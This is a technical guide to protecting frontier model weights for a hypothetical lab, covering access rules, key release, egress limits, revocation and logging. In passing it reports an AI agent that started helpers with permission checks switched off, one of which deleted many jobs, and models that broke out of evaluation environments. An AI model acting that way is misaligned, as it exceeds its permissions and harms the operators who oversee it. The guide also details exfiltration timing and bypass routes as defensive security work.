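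Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs have been judged inadequate for machines the lab does not control. Their memory isolation and code checks depend on the main processor's protected mode, so a flaw in the processor could undermine the GPU's protection too. Current accelerators also can't stop an intruder from combining several permitted operations into a sequence that leaks data. A research design called Ascend-CC removes the need to trust the main processor and checks the order of operations. Alternatively, the lab can merge many operations into a few larger ones and verify that none of them can leak data. This needs no help from the chip maker but makes the lab's software harder to write.

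Chip makers need years to close such gaps, so Thiergart and colleagues advise labs to raise their requirements while the makers are still designing the chip. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing fourth among AI security priorities, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. NIST (2026) has published a draft on protecting AI workloads in the cloud with confidential computing.

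### Separation on the network and in storage

Even a server that passes every check may share its fast network with other customers' machines. InfiniBand separates customers with partition keys, which are numbers that determine which machines can communicate. Other keys stop a customer from changing the network's settings. None of these keys encrypts the data, and encryption between servers is still uncommon on these networks because it is hard to do at full speed.

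Nanos and colleagues found two clusters with badly configured partitions. In the first, the provider created a new partition for its customer but left the default one active, and the testers could see 532 names and connection points, including other customers'. In the second, they could see 80 machines, although their own four couldn't communicate with each other. The provider said one of the missing keys was due to its hurry to hand over the servers, so a lab that presses a supplier to deliver early should expect such mistakes.

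Larkfield can easily test the partitions by listing everything visible on the network from one of its own servers and comparing the result with its inventory. If an unknown machine appears, the supplier has to correct the partitions before the lab continues. Larkfield should repeat the test whenever the supplier adds customers or replaces a switch, because these changes may make a correct setting wrong.

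Larkfield should test shared storage in a similar way, by trying to open a second test account's files from its own servers. It should also encrypt sensitive files before they leave its machines, with keys the supplier never holds, so that a mistake in the supplier's permissions exposes only unreadable data. Monitoring systems can also reveal information. One provider's dashboard showed each customer only its own figures, but the access token behind it could be used to read every customer's, including project names and GPU usage.

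For a valuable model, the simplest option is not to share switches or storage. Larkfield can ask for a cluster with its own, which costs more and may take longer to arrive. If the supplier can't provide one, the model should run somewhere else.

### Giving the machines back

At the end of the contract, Larkfield should first revoke the servers' identities, so that nothing left on them can connect to its other systems. It should then erase the disks, clear the TPMs, restart the GPUs to clear their memory, and reinstall the firmware and network-card software. Finally, it should remove its accounts from the management controllers and close the network links. The supplier should confirm in writing that it has deleted any backups and logs it holds. Before handover, an engineer who didn't do the erasing should check a sample of servers for leftover data.

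Erasing disks is much easier if they have been encrypted since the first day. Larkfield can then make the data unreadable in seconds by destroying the keys, even on a disk that failed months earlier and has left the building.

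## Deciding what each identity may do and where weights may go

Maria, her job and the server it runs on can now prove their identities, but Larkfield still has to decide what each may do. Suppose Maria joins the interpretability team, which studies how models work by examining their weights. The head of security writes a rule that interpretability staff may read the weights of Model A, but only through approved jobs in environments 1 and 5 (the public cloud and Larkfield's own site). None of Larkfield's systems can enforce this rule as written.

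### One rule in three systems

Larkfield first has to define the rule's terms exactly, including whether contractors count as staff, who approves a job, and whether a job that may read the weights may also save a copy. It can keep the answers in a file, with separate fields for the people, the action, the model, the places and the permitted jobs. An engineer, or a program that generates settings, then turns the file into rules for each system.

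In the public cloud, Larkfield stores the weights in an AWS bucket and runs jobs on its own Kubernetes cluster. At its own site, it stores the weights on a file server with Unix permissions and runs jobs under Slurm.

In AWS, an administrator creates a role that can fetch files whose names begin with `model-a/`, and lets only the approved job's SPIFFE name use it. A policy on the bucket denies every request except those this role makes from inside Larkfield's private network. An explicit denial in AWS overrides any permission, so Model A stays protected even if a colleague later grants somebody "read all storage". But AWS receives only the job's identity, so it can't check whether someone from interpretability or from sales started the job. Larkfield's issuer could add Maria's team to the job's token for AWS to check, though AWS would then be relying on the issuer to record the team correctly.

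Kubernetes can base permissions on Maria's team, because her token lists her groups. For example, an administrator can let the interpretability group start jobs in a namespace called `model-a`. But Kubernetes has no permission for "weights", and anyone who can start a program in a namespace can also use the credentials there. Maria could therefore run her own script under the identity that reads Model A. To prevent this, Larkfield needs an admission control that accepts only approved containers with approved start commands. The control must check the command as well as the container, because an approved container that includes Python will run any script Maria gives it. Larkfield should also withhold the permission to open a terminal inside a running container, which administrators often grant for debugging.

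A Unix system can enforce this rule with a group called `model-a` that can read the files and has a single member, an account that no person can log in to. A small launcher program checks that Maria is on the interpretability team and that her job is approved, then starts the job under that account. If the group contained the interpretability team instead, Maria could log in and copy the weights with an ordinary command, without running an approved job. The launcher enforces most of the rule, so a bug in it could expose the weights. Unix also normally sets a program's groups when the user's session starts, so removing someone from a group doesn't affect programs they have already started.

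| Part of the rule | AWS | Kubernetes | Unix and Slurm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability staff | sees the job, not the person | checks Maria's group | the launcher checks |
| May read | reading allows copying | no permission for weights as such | reading allows copying |
| Model A | files whose names begin with `model-a/` | a credential in one namespace | files belonging to one group |
| Only in environments 1 and 5 | checks which network the request came from | no rule; other clusters just lack the credential | no rule; other sites just lack the files |
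| Only approved jobs | checks the job's name | needs an admission control | needs the launcher |

The rule limiting weights to two environments loses the most when it is translated into each system's settings. Each system protects only its own copy of the weights, so none can stop an engineer from putting another copy on the rented cluster in environment 3, even if every setting in environments 1 and 5 is correct.

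Larkfield should therefore record, next to the rule, which parts each system can't enforce and which other control covers them. It also needs a short list of test requests with known correct results. For example, Maria's approved job should succeed in environment 1 and fail in environment 3. Her own script should fail everywhere, and so should the approved job if a salesperson starts it. Running these tests after every change will catch mistakes that a comparison of settings would miss.

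### Roles and attributes

Role-based access control gives permissions to a named role and then assigns people or programs to it. Attribute-based access control checks facts about the request, such as the person's team, the model's sensitivity and the machine's location.

Roles are easier to understand than attribute rules, and an auditor can list who holds each one. But with eight teams, six models and five environments, Larkfield could end up with 8 × 6 × 5 = 240 roles, and a sixth environment could add 48 more. A single attribute rule could replace them: a job may read a model if the team of the person running it is on the model's list and the environment has passed the review required for that model. A new environment then needs only a label that records its review.

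When access depends on attributes, anyone who can change a label can grant access. An engineer who relabels environment 3 as "SL3 reviewed", perhaps to get one job running, opens it to every model with that requirement. Larkfield should therefore protect its labels as carefully as its roles. Attributes also make it harder to find out who can read Model A, because somebody has to work through the possible combinations.

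A February 2026 risk report from Anthropic lists ten controls on its model weights, two of which are attribute-based. One rejects operations on sensitive resources from outside approved network locations, even if the credentials are valid. The other uses the clouds' own policy systems to stop anyone writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter. This directly addresses stray copies, but a cloud's policies presumably can't cover the disks of a rented bare-metal cluster.

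For a lab like Larkfield, a mixture of roles and attributes seems best. Roles suit teams and job duties, which change slowly and which managers understand. Locations, machine checks and expiry times are better handled as attributes, because building them into roles would require many more roles.

### Where the decision happens

Larkfield could send every request to one central policy engine, so that a policy change takes effect everywhere at once. But if 2,000 machines each open 500 files when a job starts, the engine has to make a million decisions and becomes a bottleneck, like a central gateway.

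The usual compromise is to write the rules centrally, decide access once when a job asks for its hourly credential, and let the local storage system enforce that decision for each file. Larkfield's own site may have no route to the central engine, so it needs a signed copy of the rules. If the lab tightens a rule at noon and the site receives new copies at midnight, the old rule applies there for 12 hours. Each copy should therefore expire. After that, the site could refuse new jobs that need unreleased weights but let running jobs continue.

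Wherever the lab decides what an identity may do, it has to enforce that decision outside the program being restricted. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's own document of that month, describes an incident in which an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start helper agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of the helpers deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the helpers from skipping the checks. A scheduler that let each agent delete only the jobs it had started would have prevented the damage even with their own checks off.

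### Approval by two people

Even if Maria's identity is genuine and the rule is correct, she could be a thief, or somebody else could be using her laptop. Requiring a second person's approval means that one dishonest employee or one stolen account isn't enough to steal the weights.

Anthropic's May 2025 report describes how its employees get access to weights. An employee authenticates with a physical security key, gives a reason and gets authorization from a second person at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. This makes theft through a single account harder, but Anthropic doesn't present it as full protection against insiders. It classes anyone who can request temporary access to systems that process weights as a "sophisticated insider", a group outside the scope of its ASL-3 security standard.

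Thiergart and colleagues would require two people to approve each sensitive command on a list the lab draws up, especially commands involving protected models and the keys that encrypt them. For operations on weights, at least one of the two must hold the highest of the draft's five clearances. The underlying US government guidance suggests rotating the approvers, because two people who always approve each other's requests can collude more easily.

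A lab can enforce the requirement with approval software or by splitting a key. With software, an administrator who controls the approval system may be able to bypass it. To split a key, the lab generates a random number of the same length and gives it to one person. The other person gets the result of combining the key with that number by "exclusive or", which flips each bit of the key where the random number has a 1:

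second share = key ⊕ first share

Either share alone is just a random number, but combining the two restores the key. An administrator who can change the software still can't produce a missing share. The complete key exists briefly when the two people combine their shares, so they should do this inside protected hardware.

A job that fails overnight can't wait for two people to approve its restart. Larkfield can instead have two people approve the program, the model and an end date in advance, and let the job restart under that approval until then. The approval should cover only one exact version of the program, or somebody could change the code after it was approved. Actions that reduce access, such as cutting off a supplier or stopping a job, should need only one person, because waiting for a second would give an intruder more time.

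### Keys for approved machines only

Encryption can restore much of what is lost when the rule is translated. If Larkfield stores Model A only in encrypted form, a copy of the files in environment 3 is useless without the key, so the lab can control the location of the weights by controlling where the key goes.

A key service holds the key and releases it in these steps:

1. The approved job starts on a server and asks for Model A's key.
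2. The server sends signed evidence of its identity and software, as it did at enrolment, together with a new public key.
3. The service checks that the machine is on the list for environments 1 and 5, and that its software is approved.
4. It checks the job's identity and looks for a current approval by two people.
5. It encrypts Model A's key with the server's new public key, so that only that server can open it.
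6. The server decrypts the weights in memory, without writing an unencrypted copy to disk.

Nobody can skip the checks by editing a Unix group or a Kubernetes role, because those systems don't hold the key.

Thiergart and colleagues propose moving the last steps from the server into the accelerator. The accelerator would keep its keys in a separate secure component and block the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting anything. Until accelerators can do all of this, Larkfield's key service also has to trust the server that houses the chip.

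The service can't take a key back from a server that has opened Model A. The server can keep the key until it restarts, and an intruder who saves the key can keep it longer. Larkfield can limit the damage by encrypting each site's copy with a different key, so that a key stolen in the public cloud doesn't open the copy at Larkfield's own site. Jobs also can't load the weights while the key service is down. Anyone who can edit the service's list of machines can admit a new one, so that change should also need two approvals.

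### How long it takes to steal a model

Even a fully approved job holds unencrypted weights in memory, and an intruder who takes over the job gains its identity and permissions. The remaining defence is to limit how much data can leave. This is practical because model weights are far larger than most secrets, so a limit too loose to delay the theft of a password can still slow the theft of a frontier model.

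Suppose Model A has one trillion weights at two bytes each:

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes = 16 trillion bits

The transfer takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, or about 44 hours at 100 megabits a second. A thief may also accept a less precise copy. Labs often store weights with fewer bits to save memory, and at four bits per weight Model A shrinks to half a terabyte, usually with some loss of quality.

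| Outbound limit | Full copy (2 TB) | Four-bit copy (0.5 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 46 days |

A limit of 100 megabits a second helps only if somebody notices the theft within 44 hours. A theft that started at 6 p.m. on a Friday would finish at about 2 p.m. on Sunday. A thief with access to two sites could take half the model from each and finish in 22 hours, so a lab with several suppliers has to set one limit for all copies of a model combined.

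A limit on speed also does little against a patient thief, which is a reason to cap the total as well. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the text that models produce, explains the appeal of such a cap. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that by any method, including hiding pieces of the model inside ordinary answers. Ten gigabytes is 0.5 per cent of Model A's weights.

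But customers need those answers. Suppose a site serves 100,000 people at once and sends each 50 tokens (pieces of words) a second, at about four bytes per token. The site would send 160 megabits a second, and a thief who took over that capacity could copy Model A in about 28 hours. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes compressing the text before it leaves, since text generally compresses much better than weights do. If the text shrank to a fifth of its size (an invented figure), the site could lower its limit to 32 megabits a second, and the theft would take nearly six days.

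The paper also suggests a more drastic arrangement, in which the most capable model never sends text outside. A weaker model writes the full answer and sends questions to the stronger one, which replies in a limited number of bits. This would allow a much tighter limit, but customers would read the weaker model's prose.

### The limits in the SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the outbound limit around the enclaves that hold the weights, so that the limit would hold even if an intruder had taken over the software undetected. They also want the traffic monitored, including for hidden data.

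Limiting how much data can leave the enclave protects the weights only if the model is much larger than the output people need from it. To keep that output small, a lab could move systems that use a lot of it inside the enclave, or remove the model's working notes from its answers. It could also have the protected model send out only the plan for an experiment and have less capable models outside the enclave carry it out.

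The draft gives no figure for the limit and lists the right threshold as an open question. A lab can calculate its own limit from the model's size and the longest time it might take to detect a theft. If Larkfield wanted 30 days to notice someone taking the four-bit copy of Model A, it would need a combined limit of about 1.5 megabits a second across all sites. That would be tolerable for a research model with a few dozen users but too low for a public service.

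### What Anthropic has done

When it announced ASL-3 in May 2025, Anthropic called its outbound limits "preliminary". It expected to lower them over time until stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, which implies that they weren't yet low enough. Setting the limits had already been useful because it required the company to find out which data was leaving its systems and why.

In February 2026 Anthropic still claimed only that its outbound limits made large thefts of weights "more time-consuming and detectable". According to the commentary on the August report, outbound limits and two-person approval were still among the ten listed controls, but Anthropic had redacted caveats to six of them without saying which six. Hiding those details from attackers is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't tell how complete the limits are.

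Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from the end of August, reports that the company had set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and had reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights. The block restricts which destinations a program can reach, but not how much it can send to a permitted one, such as a logging service. A thief might take over a permitted destination, so a lab also needs to limit the speed of outbound traffic.

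Anthropic has become more hopeful about isolated networks. According to its *Previous goals*, in May 2026 it was sceptical that they would be feasible within one to two years. By 19 October, according to its safety roadmap, it had built prototype environments to measure how much air-gapped work would reduce productivity. It hadn't concentrated on the matching physical security, and it didn't publish the effect on productivity. It planned to run some inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". The roadmap also added goals for platform security and the physical security of data centres, because Anthropic's own data centres and bare-metal deployments were growing.

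Anthropic currently uses outbound limits and a default block, and is still preparing isolated inference. It hasn't published the speed the limits allow or said that they meet its 2025 aim.

### Copying checkpoints between suppliers

A lab that uses many suppliers has to move weights between them, which outbound limits are meant to prevent. If Larkfield trains Model A on its rented cluster and wants to serve it from the public cloud, a limit of 100 megabits a second delays the launch by almost two days.

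Copying an unfinished model takes longer than copying a finished one, because resuming training requires the optimiser's state as well as the weights. The optimiser's state consists of running averages that the training software uses to decide how far to adjust each weight. In a common arrangement, the whole checkpoint takes about 14 bytes per weight, or 14 terabytes for Model A. Copying it would take 13 days at 100 megabits a second and about three hours at 10 gigabits a second.

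The easiest step is to copy less. A site that only serves customer requests doesn't need the optimiser's state, and may be able to use weights stored at one byte each. Together, these changes would cut the transfer from 14 terabytes to one. If the lab has adjusted only a small part of a model, it can send just the changes. It can also plan to finish a training run at the site where it began, though a shortage of accelerators may prevent this.

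For the copies that remain, Larkfield could open a temporary fast route with its own rules:

- Two people approve the file, the destination and the time.
- The lab encrypts the file with a key that only the destination's approved machines can get.
- The route connects to that one destination and closes once it has carried the file's size plus a small margin.
- The sending machine holds only the encrypted file and never has the key.

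The size limit also helps reveal misuse. If an intruder sends something else over the route, the real transfer will reach the limit before it finishes, prompting someone to investigate. The fixed destination matters more than the encryption, because a thief could encrypt stolen weights with their own key, and a network device can't distinguish the resulting file from a legitimate one.

The alternative is to ship disks, which Thiergart and colleagues require for anything larger than an enclave's limit. A courier who delivers 14 terabytes in 24 hours matches a connection of 1.3 gigabits a second. But someone has to encrypt the disks, track them and erase them afterwards, which would soon become a burden for a lab that copies checkpoints every day. For Larkfield, disks make sense for the unreleased research model, which should rarely move, and the temporary route makes sense for the model it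 sells.

Neither method makes the destination safer. In its 2025 report, Anthropic requires partners who host its models to have equivalent controls, including audit logs, protection against insiders and approval before a model is deployed. According to the commentary on its August 2026 report, the company still expects protecting the weights to get harder, partly because of new computing capacity from providers of uneven security maturity. Before opening a fast route, the lab should check that the receiving site meets the security level the lab has set for that model.

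### OpenAI's changes of August 2026

Research clusters need particularly strong outbound controls because they run code that nobody has read. A model in training may write thousands of programs a day and run them to see whether they work. Each program runs under an approved job's identity, so the lab cannot determine what the code will do by checking that identity again.

OpenAI tightened these controls after its models broke into Hugging Face. It immediately paused the use of frontier models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed the paused workloads one by one to decide which could resume.

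The new rules require a stronger sandbox, an environment that confines a program, for any workload that runs code written by a model or from another untrusted source. They also cover software that processes a model's output without running it as code, such as a program that grades answers, because a malicious output might exploit a flaw in that software.

OpenAI also separated its riskier workloads from the internet more strictly, designing the network so that taking over one workload or supporting service isn't enough to reach the internet or another internal network. Removing shared services has the same purpose. If 50 research jobs download software through one service that can reach the internet, a flaw in that service can let an intruder in any of those jobs reach it too. Reducing standing privileges limits what an intruder can do after escaping a sandbox.

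These measures suit Larkfield well, but the evidence for them is OpenAI's own description, and OpenAI had only started to implement some of them. Anthropic drew a similar conclusion from its own models' break-ins that summer. It admitted that its evaluations had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and moved its high-risk internal hacking tests to more strongly isolated environments.

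The stricter requirements disrupted OpenAI's work considerably. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would pause internal activities that did not meet them. OpenAI applies its strictest controls to all cyber-related work and to workloads involving Astra, a model it thought might have critical hacking ability. On 18 August, a significant number of workloads were still waiting to move to the new environments. OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, partly to strengthen its research environments and partly to extend its monitoring.

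OpenAI chose to move safety and alignment work first. Larkfield could draw up a similar order of priority before it needs one, and build a sandbox without internet access while its researchers still have somewhere else to work.

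## Revoking, recording and testing access

When Maria leaves Larkfield, an administrator disables her account at the identity provider, which stops issuing her new tokens. The credentials she already holds keep working until they expire, and her open connections and running jobs can last even longer. Larkfield can calculate in advance how long her access will last, and then test the calculation.

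### How long access can last

The longest time for which someone can keep access has three parts:

longest remaining access = time to disable the identity + remaining credential lifetime + time that a session or job outlives the credential

In the worst case, Maria gets a fresh certificate just before the administrator disables her account, so the second part is the certificate's full lifetime. She could then use the certificate in its last minute to open an SSH connection or start a job. Suppose she leaves at 17:00, the administrator takes 15 minutes, and Larkfield's servers close every SSH session after 12 hours. Her access would end at these times:

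| What Maria still has | One-hour certificate | Eight-hour certificate |
|---|---|---|
| The certificate itself | 18:15 | 01:15 the next day |
| An SSH session opened just before it expires | 06:15 the next day | 13:15 the next day |
| A six-week job started just before it expires | six weeks later | six weeks later |

The shorter certificate cuts seven hours from the total in every row, which is most of the total for the certificate itself but less than 1% of the total for the job. If the servers didn't limit session length, an SSH connection could last until somebody restarted the machine.

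Lifetimes also add up when one credential is exchanged for another. If Maria's sign-in token lasts an hour and she exchanges it in its last minute for an AWS credential that lasts 12 hours, she has almost 13 hours of access after her last sign-in. A lab that looks only at the first token's lifetime will badly underestimate how long her access can last.

The time it takes to disable an identity is often the least certain part of revoking access. Larkfield should count it from when the access should have ended, not when somebody opened a ticket. If a contractor finishes on Friday and the sponsor reports it on Tuesday, that four-day delay matters far more than the choice between one hour and eight.

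### Why sessions and jobs survive

An SSH server checks Maria's certificate only when she logs in. The connection then uses its own encryption keys, so deleting her account from a central directory doesn't close it. Her jobs also keep running, because the kernel checks a job's user number but not whether that person still works at the lab. Kubernetes does somewhat better because it checks her token with every command, but a terminal she has already opened inside a container can stay open.

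Larkfield therefore has to end these things separately. A sensible order is:

1. Disable Maria's account at the identity provider and end her browser sessions there.
2. Add her certificate's serial number to a revocation list, which SSH servers can check at login, and copy the list to every server.
3. Close her connections at the jump host, as Isambard-AI's cut-off switch can, and on any server she reaches another way.
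4. List the jobs, scheduled tasks and AI agents she started, and stop each one or give it a new owner.
5. Change every shared password she knew, and delete any local accounts and keys.

If Larkfield closed her connections before disabling her account, her tools could reconnect. Administrators are most likely to miss the last step, which matters because a shared password has no expiry date. The formula gives no limit until somebody changes that password.

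If an engineer, Maria, changes jobs during her six-week training run, the run can continue under a new owner because it has its own identity. The new owner should check that it is running the approved code and doesn't hold any of Maria's credentials. If the lab suspects that she or somebody using her account has stolen data, it should save a checkpoint and stop the run.

Programs' credentials are harder to revoke than people's. Segat notes that SPIRE lets short-lived credentials expire instead of revoking them. An administrator can stop renewals by deleting a program's registration, but its current certificate will work until it expires.

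Alternatively, a service can ask the issuer about every request. A cancellation then takes effect at once, but the issuer becomes a bottleneck, as a central policy engine would. Segat proposes an experiment to find the shortest lifetime that adds no more overhead than checking every request, but hasn't run it. It makes sense for Larkfield to check each request for rare and valuable actions, such as releasing the key to Model A, and to rely on expiry for the rest.

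### Joining the logs

Larkfield's logs should let an investigator follow one person's actions across every environment. Maria's morning might look like this once the lab has joined them:

| Time | Source | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00:12 | identity provider | staff number 317 signs in (sign-in 5501) |
| 09:00:15 | certificate issuer | certificate 48213 for staff number 317 (sign-in 5501) |
| 09:04:40 | bare-metal server | certificate 48213 logs in as `maria` |
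| 09:58:03 | Slurm | `maria` submits job 9120 |
| 10:00:01 | SPIRE | token for `train/atlas/reader` (job 9120) |
| 10:00:02 | AWS | `train/atlas/reader` opens a checkpoint (job 9120) |

Every system needs to use the same name for each person and program, or record a number that can be traced to that name. Some of these links don't exist by default. Slurm identifies users only by their Unix account, so Larkfield has to match the job to the login session. AWS logs won't include the job number unless the job supplies it when requesting the role.

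Intruders broke into Microsoft's hosted e-mail service in 2023, and missing links between tokens slowed the investigation. The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, found that customers' logs didn't show how the tokens in the attack were related. It recommends that cloud companies link all the tokens from one sign-in and show customers the link.

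The machines' clocks also have to agree. If a server's clock runs ten minutes slow, it logs a 09:04 login as 08:54, before the issuer signed the certificate, and an investigator may suspect a forgery. More seriously, servers use their clocks to decide whether a credential has expired. A clock that is an hour slow doubles the life of a one-hour credential, and someone who can set a server's clock back can make an old credential valid again. Larkfield should take the time from several sources and raise an alarm if a machine's clock drifts by more than a few seconds. The central log store should also use its own clock to stamp each record with the time it arrived.

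### Keeping copies the supplier can't change

An intruder who takes over a server can delete its logs, so each machine should send its records within seconds to a store that neither the machine's administrators nor the supplier can alter. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design* (Alam, Woods and colleagues, 2024) describes such an arrangement at Isambard-AI. The security logs go to a separate cloud account, and an outside company monitors them day and night. The university's central IT department, not the supercomputer team, runs the software that forwards logs from the login nodes.

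The intruder can still stop new records from leaving the server. Larkfield should therefore have every machine send a short message each minute, even when nothing has happened, and raise an alarm if the messages stop.

A store that belongs to one of the lab's suppliers may also fail when the lab most needs it. On 12 November 2026 a Windows defect disrupted Microsoft's e-mail service and others that depended on it. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists Defender, its security tool, and Purview, its auditing tool, among the affected services. A customer that relied on them alone could have been unable to monitor its own systems during the outage.

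How long to keep logs depends on how long an intruder might go unnoticed. The 2023 intrusion apparently began on 15 May, and the US State Department noticed it on 15 June. But the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that it could have begun earlier without showing up in the relevant logs, which Microsoft normally kept for only 30 days. The board wants providers to keep records of access to customers' data for at least six months. For systems that hold signing keys, it recommends keeping logs for as long as the key is in use and at least two years after it expires.

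The lab also has to switch on the right logs before an intrusion happens. The State Department caught the intruders because it had paid for a detailed log of who opened which mailbox and had written its own rule to flag unusual programs. The flagged activity could have been normal, and the rule had raised false alarms before, but the analysts investigated anyway. The Commerce Department hadn't bought that log. Microsoft could switch it on after the discovery but couldn't supply records it had never collected.

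Larkfield could write a similar rule for its weights that sends an alert whenever a program opens them for the first time or from a new place.

### What a supplier's own actions leave behind

A cloud customer's logs mostly record what the customer's own people and programs did. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends that providers also give customers, at no extra charge, a record of every time the provider opens their data. Larkfield should ask for this in its contracts, though it would still depend on the provider to record its own staff's access honestly.

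On rented bare metal, Larkfield can also look for traces that the supplier doesn't control. A technician who restarts a server through its management controller leaves a gap in the server's log and a start-up that no Larkfield employee ordered. New firmware changes the measurements in the TPM, and a replacement disk has a different serial number. The lab can compare each of these with the supplier's repair tickets and door records. An unexplained restart is usually a paperwork error, but somebody should investigate it.

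A person who attaches a device to a server's memory, as academic researchers did in 2025, may not appear in any of the server's logs. Joint logging is therefore much better evidence about remote access than about what happens inside the building.

### The objection to a single issuer

The main argument against a unified access model is that an attacker who steals the issuer's signing key can pose as anyone in every environment. With separate logins, a stolen administrator password for the managed cluster gives access only to that cluster.

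In 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China had a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to sign tokens for its consumer services. The group used the key to make tokens that Microsoft's e-mail system accepted as genuine, and read the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. It took about 60,000 e-mails from the State Department alone. Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June 2023, some 40 days after the first known access. It also had to clear stored data from other systems that still accepted credentials derived from the key.

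Several mistakes made one stolen key so powerful. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but it replaced consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them altogether after this process contributed to a large outage that year. No alarm warned anyone how old the key was. The key should also have worked only for consumer accounts, but Microsoft had published its consumer and business keys in one shared list, and some of its software didn't check which kind it was using.

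The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred". When the board finished its work, Microsoft still didn't know how the intruders had got the key. Joyce (2024), a board member, credits Microsoft in *Cyber Safety Review Board* with significant effort to repair its older systems. Any lab that signs its own credentials could make the same mistakes.

Separate logins are probably no safer against theft of the weights. Suppose Larkfield keeps Model A in all five environments, and separate logins leave each one with a 3% yearly chance of theft through a forgotten or badly protected account. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing the model is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%. If a unified system cuts the risk in each environment to 1% but adds a 1% chance that somebody steals the signing key, the total is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6%. With these invented figures,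 the yearly risk to the signing key would have to reach almost 10% before separate logins were safer. A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so a stolen key that gives access to all five environments is not five times as bad as a break-in at one.

The objection is much stronger for sabotage, because a key that gives access to everything greatly helps someone who wants to destroy checkpoints or stop every job at once, while a thief gains little from a second copy of the model.

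### When the issuer stops working

An issuer can also fail, and large cloud companies have had several such failures since 2025. On 12 June 2025, Google Cloud lost much of its ability to check what users and programs were allowed to do. SiliconANGLE's *Identity and access management failure in Google Cloud* (2025) attributed the outage that day to a misconfiguration of the identity system. According to Google's own fuller report, quoted in Willison (2025), the company had added code in May to the service that checks requests, introducing it one region at a time. The faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy appeared, so the gradual introduction never tested it. Then somebody added such a policy, which spread worldwide and crashed the service. Services that relied on Google Cloud could not get proper authorization, according to ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis*.

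Machines already running mostly continued. BTW Media's *One policy every region* cites Google's statement that the main failure didn't directly affect existing infrastructure, and points out that customers are vulnerable in such an outage when they need something new, such as a machine or credential. Customers also had to work out for themselves what was wrong. Google's status page acknowledged the problem about an hour after it began, according to the timeline in GitLab's *Incident Review*.

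Larkfield wants to cut off a thief's access to every environment within minutes, but this case shows that any unified model that can do this can spread a bad rule just as fast. Larkfield could revoke a single identity everywhere at once, since a mistake would affect only one person or program, and introduce all other rule changes one environment at a time. Google's experience suggests that each stage should also include requests that use the new rule.

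Amazon had a different kind of failure in October 2025, when a fault in its internal address system cut many services off from a database they relied on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* reports that its token service in Northern Virginia had errors for 88 minutes overnight and another 88 minutes the next morning. Customers who had set up Amazon's single sign-on service in that region couldn't sign in through it for about an hour and a half. Some customers also couldn't log in to the management console in other regions. Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy.

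The failure of Redshift, Amazon's data-analysis service, may be the most instructive part for a lab. Some of its machines couldn't renew their credentials, so an automatic system tried to replace them, but the outage had also stopped new machines from launching. Operators restored the last of these clusters nearly 26 hours after the database recovered. The automatic repair turned a short interruption into a long one, and a scheduler that kills any worker with an expired credential could do the same to a training run.

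For three consecutive days from 31 August 2026, users of Microsoft's e-mail and other services reported problems. Some customers also couldn't open the administration page where they would normally look for help. International Business Times' *Microsoft Outlook Down Again?* (2026) reports that Microsoft traced the problems to an authentication configuration shared by several services. Born's Tech and Windows World's *EX1464935* (2026) reproduces one customer's error message, which mentions an expired internal certificate. The blog infers that Microsoft forgot to renew it, which is plausible, but Microsoft hadn't confirmed this.

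Short-lived credentials make a lab more vulnerable to outages like these. A worker that tries to renew a one-hour credential at the halfway point has 30 minutes left if the renewal fails. To survive 88 minutes without a successful renewal, it would need a credential that lasts about three hours. Amazon reported errors and delays rather than a total stop, so some renewals would probably have succeeded. Larkfield could allow three hours for jobs that read only training data and keep one hour for jobs that read weights.

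### Replies to the objection, and their limits

A lab can keep its signing key in a hardware security module, a device that signs data but never releases the key. An intruder who takes over the issuer then can't copy the key and use it elsewhere for years. The intruder can still use the device to sign false credentials while inside, so the lab still has to compare the issuer's logs with the servers'. Where it can, Google also records each credential in a database when issuing it, so that a forgery has no matching entry. This works when the same company issues and checks the credential. AWS can't look in Larkfield's database before accepting a token, so Larkfield would find a forgery only afterwards, by comparing logs.

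The Cyber Safety Review Board also recommends replacing keys automatically, for example every month. If Microsoft had done this, a key from 2016 would have been useless in 2023. But each replacement can cause an outage if a machine misses the new key or drops the old one too early, which is why Microsoft stopped replacing its keys. A lab that replaces keys automatically every month will at least find its mistakes while people still remember how the process works.

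Separate issuers confine an outage to one environment, but they confine a stolen key only if the software that checks credentials enforces the separation. Microsoft had separate keys for consumers and businesses, but some of its software accepted either. Larkfield should regularly test the separation in its own systems by presenting a valid credential from one environment to another that should reject it. It also needs different administrators for different issuers, or one stolen administrator account would give access to them all. If every issuer relies on the same identity provider to recognise people, that provider is still a single point of failure for Maria, though not for her jobs.

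Clusters can also use stored decisions when they can't reach the central service, which would have covered most of the outages described above. But this slows the removal of access, so the formula should include the lifetime of a stored decision.

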